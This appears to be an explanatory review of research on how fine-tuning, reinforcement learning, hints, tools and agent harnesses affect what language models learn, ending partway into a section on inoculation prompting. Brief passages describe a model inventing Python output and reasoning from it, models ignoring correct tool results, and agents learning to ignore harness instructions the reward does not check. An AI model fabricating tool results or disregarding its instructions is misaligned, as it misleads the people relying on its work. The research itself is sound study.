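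Research on forgetting has found a similar pattern. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models with similar performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better than SFT. Models forgot more the further training had moved their outputs from the original model's. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes reinforcement learning's advantage mainly to its use of the model's own outputs. That would explain the far distances in the table, but not why, in C++, GRPO did so much better than SFT on the model's own solutions.

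### Is the problem SFT, or too little data?

"SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", the title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, sums up the usual view. The Spectrum results seem to support it, but GRPO trained on new attempts at every step, while SFT repeated the same 64 reference solutions. With a batch size of 64, each SFT step was a complete pass through the data, so the model had trained on each solution about 900 times when it reached 60% recall.

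Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and measured its average score on 12 benchmarks outside maths. It scored 33.8% before training and 43.8% after reinforcement learning. SFT on one correct solution per problem reached 34.9% when a larger model wrote the solutions and 38.7% when the reinforcement-trained model wrote them. With about 138,000 solutions, as many as the attempts in reinforcement learning, these scores rose to 36.7% and 43.7%. Repeating a smaller set of solutions for the same amount of computation worked less well.

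SFT can therefore produce broad gains. But the best results depended on solutions from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so they don't show that SFT could have replaced reinforcement learning. Some of the poor SFT scores may reflect answer formatting rather than reasoning. After SFT on single solutions from the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Guessing would give about 10%, so the model was probably failing to give its answers in the expected form.

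Stopping too early can also make SFT look worse. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long maths solutions. After one pass through the data, its gains outside maths were small or negative. After eight passes, its programming score on LiveCodeBench had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%. On the Spectrum, SFT on reference solutions did not recover with longer training, perhaps because 64 solutions are too few to learn anything general from. It scored 19% at both far distances after 100 steps, and 18% and 20% after 1,900.

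The evidence for programming is mixed. *LUMOS* (2026) found no clear advantage for reinforcement learning over SFT on two standard sets of short coding problems, although it found one in maths.

### Self-distillation helps nearby and hurts far away

At equal recall, self-distillation from a teacher that saw the reference solutions beat SFT on those solutions by 10 points in C++ and by 9 points on problems with new stories. But the student scored 13% on problems of the same type, 11 points below the untrained model, and 16% on unrelated problems, 6 points below the untrained model. The student's score had already fallen to 12% on both kinds of problem after 20 steps, so too little training can't explain the loss.

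Zhang and colleagues also tested the untrained model with a worked example in its prompt. When the example was the matching training problem with its solution, the model solved 65% of the original problems, 57% in C++ and 63% with new stories. When the example and the test problem were only of the same type, its success rate dropped to 17%, and when they were unrelated, to 10%. Both rates were well below its scores without an example. Adding pseudocode and a note on how the two problems were related raised the new-story score to 80%, but didn't help at the far distances.

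The self-distilled student has a similar profile even though its prompt contains no example. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training stored the demonstration's effect in the weights, including how it misleads the model when the example is a poor match. This is consistent with SDPO's failure to improve on unseen coding problems. Shorter reasoning could also be a cause, since Kim and colleagues found that teachers with full solutions taught students to stop early.

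### Hints speed up learning but narrow it

Zhang and colleagues added hints to the training problems, either pseudocode or the key algorithmic idea, and ran GRPO as before. For the maze, the key idea might be to count touching pairs of lava cells. The model reached 60% recall after 70 steps with pseudocode and 60 with the key idea, compared with 170 without hints. It could still solve the original problems without the hints, so it had not become dependent on them. It did as well as plain GRPO in C++ and about as well on problems with new stories.

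The hinted models did worse than plain GRPO on problems further from the training data. On problems of the same type, they scored 22–23%, no better than the untrained model, while plain GRPO scored 33%. On unrelated problems, they scored 27–29%, above the untrained model's 22% but below plain GRPO's 35%. So the hinted models mostly missed the broader improvement that plain GRPO produced, but hints didn't damage existing abilities as self-distillation did.

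One possible reason is that these hints give the model the part of the solution that transfers to other problems. Once the model knows that it should count touching pairs, it only has to write the program. On a different graph problem, it has to find the idea itself, and hinted training gave it less practice at that. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that the hint ties learning to the particular training problem, but they did not test this.

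### Fewer steps as a rival explanation

At equal recall, the hinted models had also had less than half as much training. That alone could matter, because a model can keep improving on other problems after it has mastered its training problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small maths model on a single problem. The model solved that problem almost every time by step 100, but its average score on other problems rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540.

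The checkpoints that Zhang and colleagues report allow a rough comparison at equal numbers of steps.

| Training | Steps | Same problem | In C++ | New story | Same type | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60 | 41% | 34% | 32% | 24% | 29% |
| GRPO with key-idea hints | 60 | 60% | 56% | 35% | 22% | 29% |
| GRPO | 120 | 51% | 46% | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| GRPO with key-idea hints | 110 | 70% | 63% | 42% | 21% | 30% |

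At 60 steps, the hints had greatly improved scores on problems close to the training data while barely lowering them on more distant ones. At 110 to 120 steps, the two models were still level on unrelated problems, so the shorter training could explain that part of the original gap. It doesn't explain the gap on problems of the same type, where plain GRPO had improved by nine points since step 60 and the hinted model hadn't improved.

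The gap remains at one far distance and vanishes at the other, which is odd given how similar the two sets of problems are. Twelve points is about eight problems out of 64, and each row comes from one checkpoint. The number of steps may also overstate how much the hinted model trained, if the hints made some problems too easy.

Comparing models trained with equal computation would show a developer which method gives the better model. By that standard, hints look good here, unless the developer cares mainly about new problems of the same type. Steps only approximate computation, which also includes producing the hints and varies with the length of the attempts. Matching models by recall shows how much someone can infer from a training score alone. Two models that both solve 60% of their training problems can differ by 11 points on similar problems if only one of them trained with hints.

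### How far the result extends

The hint result comes from one 4-billion-parameter model and 64 problems. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison of SFT and GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and GRPO again scored higher at every distance. At 50% recall, GRPO scored 18% on problems of the same type and 9% on unrelated ones, while SFT scored 11% and 7%.

They also repeated the experiment with 256 training problems, four times as many. GRPO kept its lead in C++ and a smaller one with new stories, but its lead of 13 or 14 points at the two far distances disappeared. This weakens the case that SFT inherently narrows learning. The larger experiment retrained only the SFT and GRPO models, so it is unclear whether the disadvantage of training with hints would disappear too. A model that has to learn 256 different ideas may have to learn something more general, with or without hints.

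### Why prefixes could still help

These findings are compatible with the gains from PrefixRL and POPE, which used much harder problems. Zhang and colleagues chose problems that the model could solve at least once in eight attempts, and its average success rate was 26%. At that rate, about 91% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures, so plain GRPO had plenty to learn from. It had very little to learn from on the PrefixRL and POPE problems, and a hint that narrows learning is still useful when the model would otherwise learn almost nothing.

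PrefixRL and POPE also train on the same problems without prefixes. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) found some benefit from withdrawing help during training, with an average score of 62.6% when hints faded and 60.8% when they stayed fixed. A prefix is also a weaker instruction than a named method. Setlur and colleagues found that a model can learn to abandon the approach in its prefix. Pseudocode for the whole algorithm, however, gives the model little reason to look for an alternative.

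Setlur and colleagues compared methods using equal computation, and PrefixRL beat the strongest alternative by 12% on AIME 2025. Qu and colleagues also judged POPE by its success on new competition problems. Neither study compared models with equal scores on their training problems. Prefix training could therefore produce a better model with the same computation and still transfer less than plain reinforcement learning would if it reached the same training score.

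## Does training with tools weaken reasoning without them?

Unlike a hint, which gives away part of a solution, a tool does part of the work. With a code interpreter, the model alternates between reasoning and running Python, often for many rounds, until it gives a final answer. With an image-cropping tool, the model writes the coordinates of a rectangle and gets back an enlarged view of that part of the picture. Tool-integrated reinforcement learning usually runs GRPO on such rollouts and rewards a correct final answer. The update normally covers only the tokens the model wrote, not the tool's output.

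Training with tools could weaken or strengthen a model's reasoning without them. If a model uses Python to find the roots of x⁴ − 3x² + 1 = 0, the reward reinforces that call instead of the substitution t = x². If this happens often, the model doesn't learn to do that work itself, and it should end up worse without tools than a model that never had them. But it should end up better if the tools help it learn. Seeing the four roots could help the model notice how the equation factorises, and tools turn some groups where every rollout failed into groups with some successes, which GRPO can learn from.

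Testing these predictions requires training one model with tools and one without, then testing both without tools. Many studies leave out part of this. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MEDVISTAGYM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about medical images. It scored 63.1% with tools, while a version that had no tools in either training or testing scored 52.7%. That is a good argument for using the tools, but the two models differed in both training and testing, so the comparison can't show what the first model learned to do without tools.

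### Cropping images

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the full comparison with a crop-and-zoom tool. They trained two models on about 15,000 image questions: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not been trained with this tool before, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. They tested both models on six benchmarks that depend on fine visual detail.

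| Model | Tool-free accuracy after training without the tool | Tool-free accuracy after training with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.8% | 68.1% |

Across all the checkpoints, the two kinds of training differed by just under two points on average, so these final gaps are small. The result counts equally against a general weakening and a general benefit. But it is a weak test of the first prediction, because a crop tool gives the model a closer look and the model still has to do the reasoning.

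Ma and colleagues also split the improvement during tool training into two parts:

change in aided score = change in unaided score + change in the tool's advantage

The tool's advantage is the aided score minus the unaided score at the same checkpoint. A change in the aided score is therefore the change in the unaided score plus the change in the tool's advantage. When the absolute sizes of these two parts are added up over the whole run, the tool's share is 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. Most of what looked like learning to use the tool was therefore improvement that also showed up without it. Because the shares count absolute size, the 0.22 is not a contribution to Qwen3-VL's gain. Its tool advantage shrank during training because its unaided score rose faster than its aided one.

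The tool's advantage has four components. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the tool. With the tool available, it might correctly answer seven of the 40 questions it had missed, six by calling the tool and one without calling it. It might also miss five that it had answered correctly, three after a call and two without one. The advantage is then 6 + 1 − 3 − 2, or two points. In both models, training mainly reduced the losses. The gain from calls levelled off in one model and fell in the other, partly because the models missed fewer questions without the tool, which left fewer to fix.

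Training helped little with questions that the model could not answer without the tool, either before or after training. Ma and colleagues inspected a sample of those that Qwen2.5-VL also got wrong with the tool available. In 82 of the 100 cases where it did not call the tool, it should have. In the 99 cases where it did, it cropped the wrong area 52 times and cropped the right area but still answered incorrectly 37 times. A small bonus for correct answers that used the tool made this model call it more often, which increased both the gains and the losses.

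A fair tool-free test also has to remove the tool's description from the prompt. When Ma and colleagues described the tool but forbade its use, average accuracy fell from 48.4% to 42.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 53.0% to 40.0% for Qwen3-VL. An evaluator who only disabled the tool could mistake the distracting effect of the description for lost ability.

### Running code

A code interpreter can do much more of the work of solving a problem, and there is direct evidence that training with one can weaken reasoning without it. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aimed to teach Qwen3 models to use tools without weakening their already strong reasoning in text. The table shows tool-free results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems.

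| Training | Accuracy | Attempts cut off at the token limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 0% |
| SFT on solutions that use tools | 34.1% | 44% |
| SFT on a mixture of tool-using and text-only solutions | 49.0% | 19% |
| Full recipe, including reinforcement learning | 58.5% | – |

The 20-point drop in the second row comes from a change in the weights, since the model was tested without tools both before and after training. In one example, the model wrote a Python program, invented its output and reasoned from the invented result. It did this several times, then wrote more than 1,500 near-identical lines until it ran out of tokens.

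This looks more like a bad habit than a loss of mathematical ability. If every attempt that hit the limit counts as wrong, the attempts that finished were right about 61% of the time, compared with 54% for the original model. Easier problems probably finish more often, which biases the comparison in the trained model's favor, but there is little sign that the model forgot how to solve problems. Tools may also not be the only cause. The solutions came from GPT-OSS-120B, another company's model, and SFT on solutions from a smaller model in the same family also did damage in Zhang and colleagues' programming experiments, which involved no tools. A control trained only on text solutions from the same teacher would separate the effect of the tools from that of the teacher.

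Mixing in text-only solutions recovered about three-quarters of the loss and barely reduced performance with tools. The full recipe also limited the solutions to 16,000 tokens and then applied reinforcement learning to 4,325 very hard problems. Without tools, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model beat the original on four of five competition benchmarks but fell from 82.5% to 79.2% on AIME 2025, equal to one problem out of 30. The 30-billion-parameter version improved on four and stayed at zero on the fifth. Both models did far better with tools, scoring 96.7% and 99.2% on AIME 2025.

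Cheng and colleagues included every reinforcement learning problem in two forms, one with tools and one without, so the model kept practising without tools. They did not report a run on the same problems with text alone, which might have improved tool-free reasoning more, so the tool-free gains cannot be credited to the tools. Their results do show that a developer can add tool use and keep tool-free reasoning if training includes both.

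### Taking the tools away during training

*Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats tools as a scaffold to remove before training ends. It first examines the effects of ordinary tool training. From the same starting point, a model trained with visual tools learned faster than one trained with plain GRPO and peaked higher, at 0.76 against 0.72, but then declined while the GRPO model kept improving. The higher peak doesn't show better unaided ability, because the score includes the tools' help, which was worth up to 6.4 points.

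Among questions that the tools' output helps the model to answer, they then counted those that the tool-trained model could answer without tools and the plainly trained model could not. A model shrinks an image before processing it, which can destroy small details. The share of such questions peaked at about 19% and fell back to 14% where the evidence survived the shrinking, but stayed near 2% where it did not. This measure leaves out questions that only the plainly trained model could answer, so it can't establish that tool training was better overall. But it does suggest that a model can learn from a tool to read small print only if the print survives in the model's input.

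Tool-to-Self tries to make this learning deliberate. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first trains on examples where a text reader, chart parser or object finder turns a wrong answer into a right one, and it practises predicting the tool's output. During reinforcement learning, the chance that a tool call runs falls steadily from 100% to zero over 500 steps. When a call doesn't run, the model predicts the output and continues from its prediction. The real tool still runs in the background, with its output hidden from the model, and the model earns a reward for matching that output. Self-distillation adds a teacher that is given the real output.

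Without tools, the finished model beat a model trained with plain GRPO from the same starting point on all 13 benchmarks. The largest gain was 11.9 points on V*, a test of finding small objects, but plain GRPO had lowered the original model's score on that test by 5.2 points. The table gives tool-free averages for the main variants. Among questions where the evidence survived, the last column gives the share that a variant could answer and plain GRPO could not.

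| Training | Average | Share gained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 70.8% | – |
| Tool-to-Self | 74.3% | 42% |
| All tools withdrawn at step 250 | 72.5% | 27% |
| A cost for each tool call instead of a schedule | 71.9% | 13% |
| No early practice at predicting tool output | 71.5% | 18% |
| No reward for matching the tool, no self-distillation | 72.1% | 16% |

Gradually withdrawing the tool helped, much as fading out some hints did, but learning to predict the tool's output mattered at least as much. This result is the best support for the second prediction, and it depends on the model learning from the tool's output. Cheng and colleagues' model also made up tool output, with very poor results, whereas Cui and colleagues trained theirs to make its invented output match the real output.

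### Worse reasoning while the tool is there

Other studies report that tools make reasoning worse, but most of them compare the same weights with and without tool access, so they measure the effect of having a tool available rather than of training with one.

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven commercial models on 1,000 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. A code interpreter raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. Among correct answers, however, solutions written with the interpreter omitted slightly more of the reference solution's steps (48.8%, against 46.2% without it), and a GPT-5 judge preferred the tool-free solution 52.4% of the time. Models with the interpreter often checked many cases by computer when the problem required a mathematical argument.

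Contrary to the average, the judge preferred the tool-assisted reasoning of two models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which were also the two that gained most accuracy from the tool. Solutions with more tool calls tended to have worse reasoning, but harder problems probably need more calls, so difficulty may explain the link. Adding one sentence that told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints was enough for the judge to prefer its new solutions to its old tool-assisted ones, though accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. This suggests the model had not lost the ability to reason better, since an instruction couldn't have restored it.

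*ReVision* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, on 11,572 questions about images. Search and code tools raised the model's accuracy from 57.8% to 60.1%, but its answers to 9.7% of the questions went from right to wrong. Some of these reversals would occur between any two runs, because the model's output varies. Its stretches of reasoning between tool calls were also 60% to 90% shorter than its reasoning without tools. When the model could choose to re-examine the image in a separate call with no tools, accuracy rose to 64.7% without any training, so it still had the ability to reason without them.

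Needless tool calls are partly a product of training. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't penalize a call that adds nothing. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that a more balanced reward cut unnecessary calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy. This training changed the weights in a way that altered the models' habit of calling tools, but fewer calls at equal accuracy don't show how well the models would do without any. Some unnecessary calls only confirm an answer the model has already reached, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) illustrates with Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

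Models can also trust a tool too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined models that had learned to use Python through reinforcement learning. In at least 15% of their wrong answers, the code had produced the right result and the model ignored it. One model worked out 18 by hand, got the correct 17 from Python and answered 18. The paper proposes a remedy that doesn't change the model's weights. It measures how confident the model was in each token of its code, then tells the model either to accept the result or to think again. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points. The models had access to the tool in all these tests, so the results don't measure how well they reason without it.

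### When tool-free ability matters

If a model will always have a reliable interpreter, its ability to do long arithmetic or search thousands of cases without one matters little in practice. For such work, the score with tools is the relevant one, as long as the tools it uses resemble those it trained with.

Reasoning without tools matters when a tool may be missing, or too slow or expensive to call every time. Cui and colleagues' model ran 3.6 times as fast without its tools. Reasoning without tools also matters when the user needs a proof or an explanation, not just a correct number.

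A model that always has a tool still has to decide what to compute and notice when the result makes no sense. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-30B-Thinking first worked through a counting problem without code and got 2420/32, or 75.625, which can't be a count. It then wrote a program that made the same wrong assumptions. The program rounded down to 75, and the model gave that as its answer instead of the correct 88.

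## Do agents learn the task or the harness they were trained in?

Besides providing tools, an agent's harness sets their names and call format, the text the agent sees after each step, how much of the history stays in its input, when it has to plan or check its work, and when the attempt ends. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, one harness might accept Go(receptacle="drawer 1") and return only what is in the drawer. Another might call the same action NavigateTo and also return a list of the tools that would work at that moment.

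To heat a mug, an agent has to find it, take it to the microwave and turn the microwave on, writing each tool call in the format the harness requires. A successful rollout earns one reward for all of this, so training reinforces the plan and the harness's conventions together. If a tool has the same name in every rollout, memorising the name works as well as reading the tool's description in the prompt. An agent that relies on the memorised name may fail when the name changes, even if its plan is still good.

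### Three forms of overfitting

The KwaiKAT team at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, describes three ways an agent can overfit to its harness in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which presents a coding agent. In format overfitting, the agent depends on one tool-call format, and more of its calls fail when that format changes. In context-structure overfitting, it depends on the order in which the harness arranges the history. In control-flow overfitting, it relies on the harness to prompt it to reflect or stop, and plans badly in a harness that doesn't.

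The team asserts all three without measuring any of them. It tried to fix the problem by training in several harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, but it doesn't compare the result with a model trained in only one. Most of its evaluations also ran in Claude Code, so they can't show how the agent does in an unfamiliar harness. The three claims are plausible observations from people who train such agents, but the evidence for them has to come from other work.

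### Changing the tools after training

Kim, Choi and colleagues built three harnesses for ALFWorld in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (ICML 2026). The sparse one gives a one-line description of each tool and returns only the result of each step. The middle one adds a list of the tools that would work in the current situation. The rich one also explains when each tool works and what it is for, and shows what the agent is carrying.

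The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and with GiGPO, which compares individual steps as well as whole attempts. They then tested each agent in the harness it had trained in, with three versions of the tools: the original 13, the same 13 with new names, and the 13 merged into five. In the merged version, going to a drawer becomes `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. The prompt always described the tools in use. The table shows success rates for the 7-billion-parameter model.

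| Training | Harness | Original tools | Renamed | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sparse | 7.4% | 7.9% | 13.5% |
| None | Rich | 29.0% | 26.3% | 35.8% |
| GRPO | Sparse | 55.6% | 54.3% | 2.7% |
| GRPO | Middle | 76.2% | 78.2% | 63.6% |
| GRPO | Rich | 77.9% | 74.8% | 53.0% |
| GiGPO | Sparse | 81.0% | 74.9% | 33.2% |
| GiGPO | Middle | 83.0% | 83.0% | 37.8% |
| GiGPO | Rich | 86.9% | 82.5% | 69.6% |

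New names alone did little harm, but merging the tools did a lot. With the merged tools, the agent trained with GRPO in the sparse harness did worse than the untrained model. The agent trained with GiGPO in the sparse harness wrote 81% of its calls in an invalid form, such as GoTo("countertop 1"), which matches neither the old tools nor the new ones. This is good evidence of format overfitting, because the destination was often sensible. The agent may have kept much of its skill at the task but couldn't use it without a valid call.

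The agent trained with GiGPO in the rich harness wrote 95.7% of its calls in a valid form, though about a third of those were impossible at that point in the task. The agent still had the rich harness at test time, and the harness's long explanations of the new tools help even an untrained model, so this result doesn't show that training in the rich harness taught a more general skill. The list of usable tools comes from the simulator, and an agent outside a simulation may have nothing like it. Testing the same agent in the sparse harness would show how much it can do without this help.

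Kim and colleagues ran the opposite test, adding the rich harness only after training in the sparse one. The GRPO agent scored 55.4% with the added help, no better than without it, although the same help had raised the untrained model's score by more than 20 points. In one type of task, the agent has to examine an object under a lamp by holding the object and turning the lamp on. The untrained model managed this 18% of the time in the sparse harness. The trained agent never did, even in the rich harness, which includes exact instructions for these tasks. It seems to have stopped using instructions that were absent during training. The GiGPO agent scored 82.2% with the added help, against 86.9% for an agent trained in the rich harness throughout.

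### Changing the tasks after training

Kim and colleagues also trained agents only on the hardest type of task, moving two objects, and tested them on all six types. With GiGPO, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 28.8% in the sparse harness and 73.4% in the rich one. With GRPO, success at heating tasks was 0.9% in the sparse harness and 29.1% in the rich one. They cite this gap as evidence that a rich harness helps skills transfer. However, the untrained model already succeeded at 35.9% of heating tasks in the rich harness, so GRPO training transferred nothing to them. Skills did transfer with GiGPO, which raised success at these tasks to 56.4%.

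Kim and colleagues' conference abstract overstates the case when it calls a harness a prerequisite for training the smaller model at all. When the 3-billion-parameter model trained on all the tasks, it went from 1.3% to 56.0% in the sparse harness, presumably because the easier tasks gave it some successes to learn from. When it trained only on tasks of medium difficulty, it learned nothing in the sparse harness but reached an overall score of 69.7% with GRPO in the rich one. On the hardest tasks alone, it didn't learn even in the rich harness.

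### From one harness to another

The ALFWorld agents faced new tools or tasks in the same harness, but Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the whole harness in *OpenForge RL*. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on everyday office tasks, such as reading email or updating a helpdesk ticket, first with SFT on a stronger model's successful attempts and then with GRPO. One version trained only in ZeroClaw, a lightweight harness, and the other trained on the same tasks in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The table shows success rates on ClawEval, a separate benchmark.

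| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

The agent trained in ZeroClaw improved by 13.5 points there, 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, so some skill clearly carried over to harnesses it had not trained in. Measured in points, the gains in OpenClaw and Codex are a quarter to a third of the gain in ZeroClaw. The relative gains are closer, at 29% and 38% against 42% in ZeroClaw, because the model started from such low scores in the other two harnesses.

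Training in all three harnesses raised the scores by 9.5 points in OpenClaw and 20.3 in Codex. The agent had now practised in both harnesses, so these larger gains are not evidence of better transfer. They do show how much the agent trained only in ZeroClaw had missed, since its gain in Codex was almost 16 points smaller. Testing whether variety helps in an unfamiliar harness would require training in two of the three and testing in the third. The best hint of a broader benefit is that the agent with more varied training scored 2.5 points higher in ZeroClaw than the agent trained only there.

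### The parallel with robotics

Robot developers have a similar problem with simulators. A controller trained with one fixed value for friction may fail on a real floor, so developers vary friction, weights and lighting at random during training. The controller then can't rely on any one value, and real conditions are more likely to fall within the range it was trained on. This is called domain randomisation, and the KwaiKAT team describes varied harnesses as a form of it.

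Agents have an easier problem than robots in one way, because an agent can usually find the names and formats of its tools in the prompt, while a robot has to infer how slippery the floor is. Varied training mainly has to keep the agent reading those details. But a robot that practices at low and high friction is also prepared for the values in between. Harnesses don't lie on a scale like this, and a new one may have features that none of the training harnesses had.

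In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with both kinds of novelty. They wrote three versions of each of five harness components: the system prompt, the tools, the format of tool results, the history shown to the agent, and whether it had to plan first or could work freely. The tools had ordinary, related or meaningless names, with decoy tools added in the last two versions. The agent saw either its full history or a summary of the older parts.

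Five components with three versions each give 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. Training used 18 of these, chosen so that each version appears six times and each pair of versions from different components appears twice. Testing used 18 other combinations of the same components, plus Claude Code, which the agents had not seen in training. The table shows average scores on three benchmarks after training with GRPO.

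| Model | Test harness | Untrained | Trained in one harness | Trained in 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | New combinations | 19.3% | 31.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Claude Code | 24.5% | 28.6% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | New combinations | 30.8% | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | Claude Code | 32.0% | 35.4% | 41.2% |

The new combinations are a mild test, since the agents trained in 18 harnesses had practised with every part. Claude Code is a stricter test, and varied training also added 6 to 9 points there. With PPO, another reinforcement learning method, varied training added about 2.5 points for the smaller model and 6 for the larger.

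On one of the benchmarks, Bai and colleagues also tested the larger model in the plain harness that the single-harness agent had trained in. There, the single-harness agent scored 59.8% and the one trained in 18 scored 59.6%. In the new combinations, their scores fell to 48.1% and 58.6%. Like the hinted programming models, the two agents differed greatly in what they had learned, even though they scored about the same under training conditions.

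### Using other harnesses as temporary help

A developer who cares about only one harness can still benefit from training in others. In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use alternative harnesses as a scaffold for hard tasks. They had a language model write variants of DeepSeek's open-source harness, each fixing a particular kind of failure. During training, the agent tries each task eight times in the original harness. If every attempt fails, it tries again in eight variants picked for that task, and GRPO trains on those attempts instead.

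The table shows how often the trained 4-billion-parameter model solved a task at least once in three attempts. All attempts used the original harness. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, SWE-Gym involves repairing software, and DBBench involves querying databases.

| Training | AppWorld | SWE-Gym | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 19.4% | 59.0% |
| GRPO, original harness only | 60.3% | 24.4% | 66.7% |
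| GRPO with extra attempts at failed tasks | 61.8% | 25.6% | 67.3% |
| GRPO, mixed with Claude Code | 57.6% | 25.6% | 65.7% |
| GRPO, mixed with four variants | 58.8% | 26.9% | 64.7% |
| Harness-S | 67.6% | 38.8% | 73.3% |

Extra attempts in the original harness gave only a small gain, so the benefit of Harness-S came mostly from the harness variants. The agent was tested without those variants, so this is direct evidence that an agent can keep a skill it learned with a harness's help after that help is removed. In one training task, the agent failed all eight attempts to recover an account on Venmo, a payment app, then succeeded with a variant. After training, it recovered an Amazon account in the original harness by reading the emailed code, resetting the password and checking that it worked. The model trained with plain GRPO read the inbox but never changed the password.

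The trained agent also relied less on the harness variants. Choosing a suitable harness for each task raised the average success rate on AppWorld by 13.5 points before training, but by only 4.6 points after.

Simply mixing harnesses throughout training gave lower scores than plain GRPO on two of the three benchmarks. The drops were only one to three points, and the Harness-S results varied by about two points between runs, so mixing may not have hurt performance. But it didn't help much in the original harness. Zhang and colleagues found that in Claude Code and OpenClaw, the Harness-S agent beat both plain GRPO and the mixture with Claude Code, but still did worse than in its original harness.

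### Variety or simplicity?

Yu and colleagues conclude that simpler harnesses are easier to learn. Their fully trained agent scored 45.1% in a basic loop of reasoning and tool calls and 48.5% in ZeroClaw, but 20.9% in OpenClaw and 32.5% in Codex. However, the harnesses differed in more than simplicity. The benchmark's tools plugged directly into the first two, while in the other two the agent had to learn about them from separate files. Training also raised the agent's score most in Codex, one of the complex harnesses.

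A harness that is easy to learn also isn't necessarily good preparation for others. Bai and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model separately in four harnesses, and the agent trained in the plainest one transferred worst. It averaged 28.6% in Claude Code, while the other three agents scored 32.7% to 36.1%. The best had trained with renamed tools, decoys, heavily summarised history and compulsory planning. That harness may have resembled Claude Code more closely, or its awkwardness may have made the agent read instructions more carefully.

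Training in the best single harness therefore came within about a point of the 37.2% from training in 18, so much of the apparent benefit of variety in Claude Code depends on comparing it with the plainest harness. Variety helps more clearly across the new combinations, where training in 18 harnesses beat training in the best single one by five points. It also means the developer doesn't have to guess which single harness will transfer well.

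Training in more harnesses doesn't always help. On one benchmark, the agent scored 37.3% in new combinations of components after training in one harness, 48.8% after training in three chosen to include every version of every component, and 52.8% after training in the balanced set of 18. Training in 18 harnesses picked at random gave 47.9%, slightly less than the three chosen ones. With the same amount of training, using all 243 harnesses also did worse than using the balanced 18, even though the 243 included the test harnesses. The reason is unclear, since each version of each component is equally common in both sets.

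Simple harnesses are easier to vary. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi reports training a coding agent in four small harnesses made from interchangeable parts. Xiaomi rejected commercial harnesses for training because their parts are hard to vary separately and because they contain many instructions that the reward doesn't check, which the agent can learn to ignore. During training, the agent's average score in three harnesses it hadn't trained in (Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent) rose from about 50% to 66%. Without a comparison agent trained in a single harness, we can't tell how much of this gain came from variety.

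Training in varied harnesses appears to help transfer more than training in a simple one, and a few well-chosen differences between harnesses may provide most of the benefit. Neither variety nor simplicity replaces practice in the harness the agent will use. A developer who knows which harness that is should include it in training and add others mainly to prepare the agent for changes to it.

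## Can a training prompt keep a model from learning an unwanted trait?

An agent whose skill works only in its training harness has learned less than its developer wanted. Inoculation prompting aims to make an unwanted trait depend on the training context in the same way. When training examples show a good trait and a bad one together, the developer adds to each example an instruction asking for the bad trait, then removes the instruction after fine-tuning. If the method works, the model mostly stops showing the bad trait but keeps the good one.

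### What inoculation can suppress

Two teams introduced the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school maths problems with answers in capitalised Spanish. The model then used capitalised Spanish in ordinary conversation too. When every training example instead began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish without that line, but still often used capitals.

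They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. After inoculation against Spanish, 35% of the model's answers were in capitalised English under one neutral test prompt, and 75% were when that prompt also said "Be concise". The training data contained no English answers. Inoculation against capitals worked better, with at least 96% of answers in normally capitalised Spanish.

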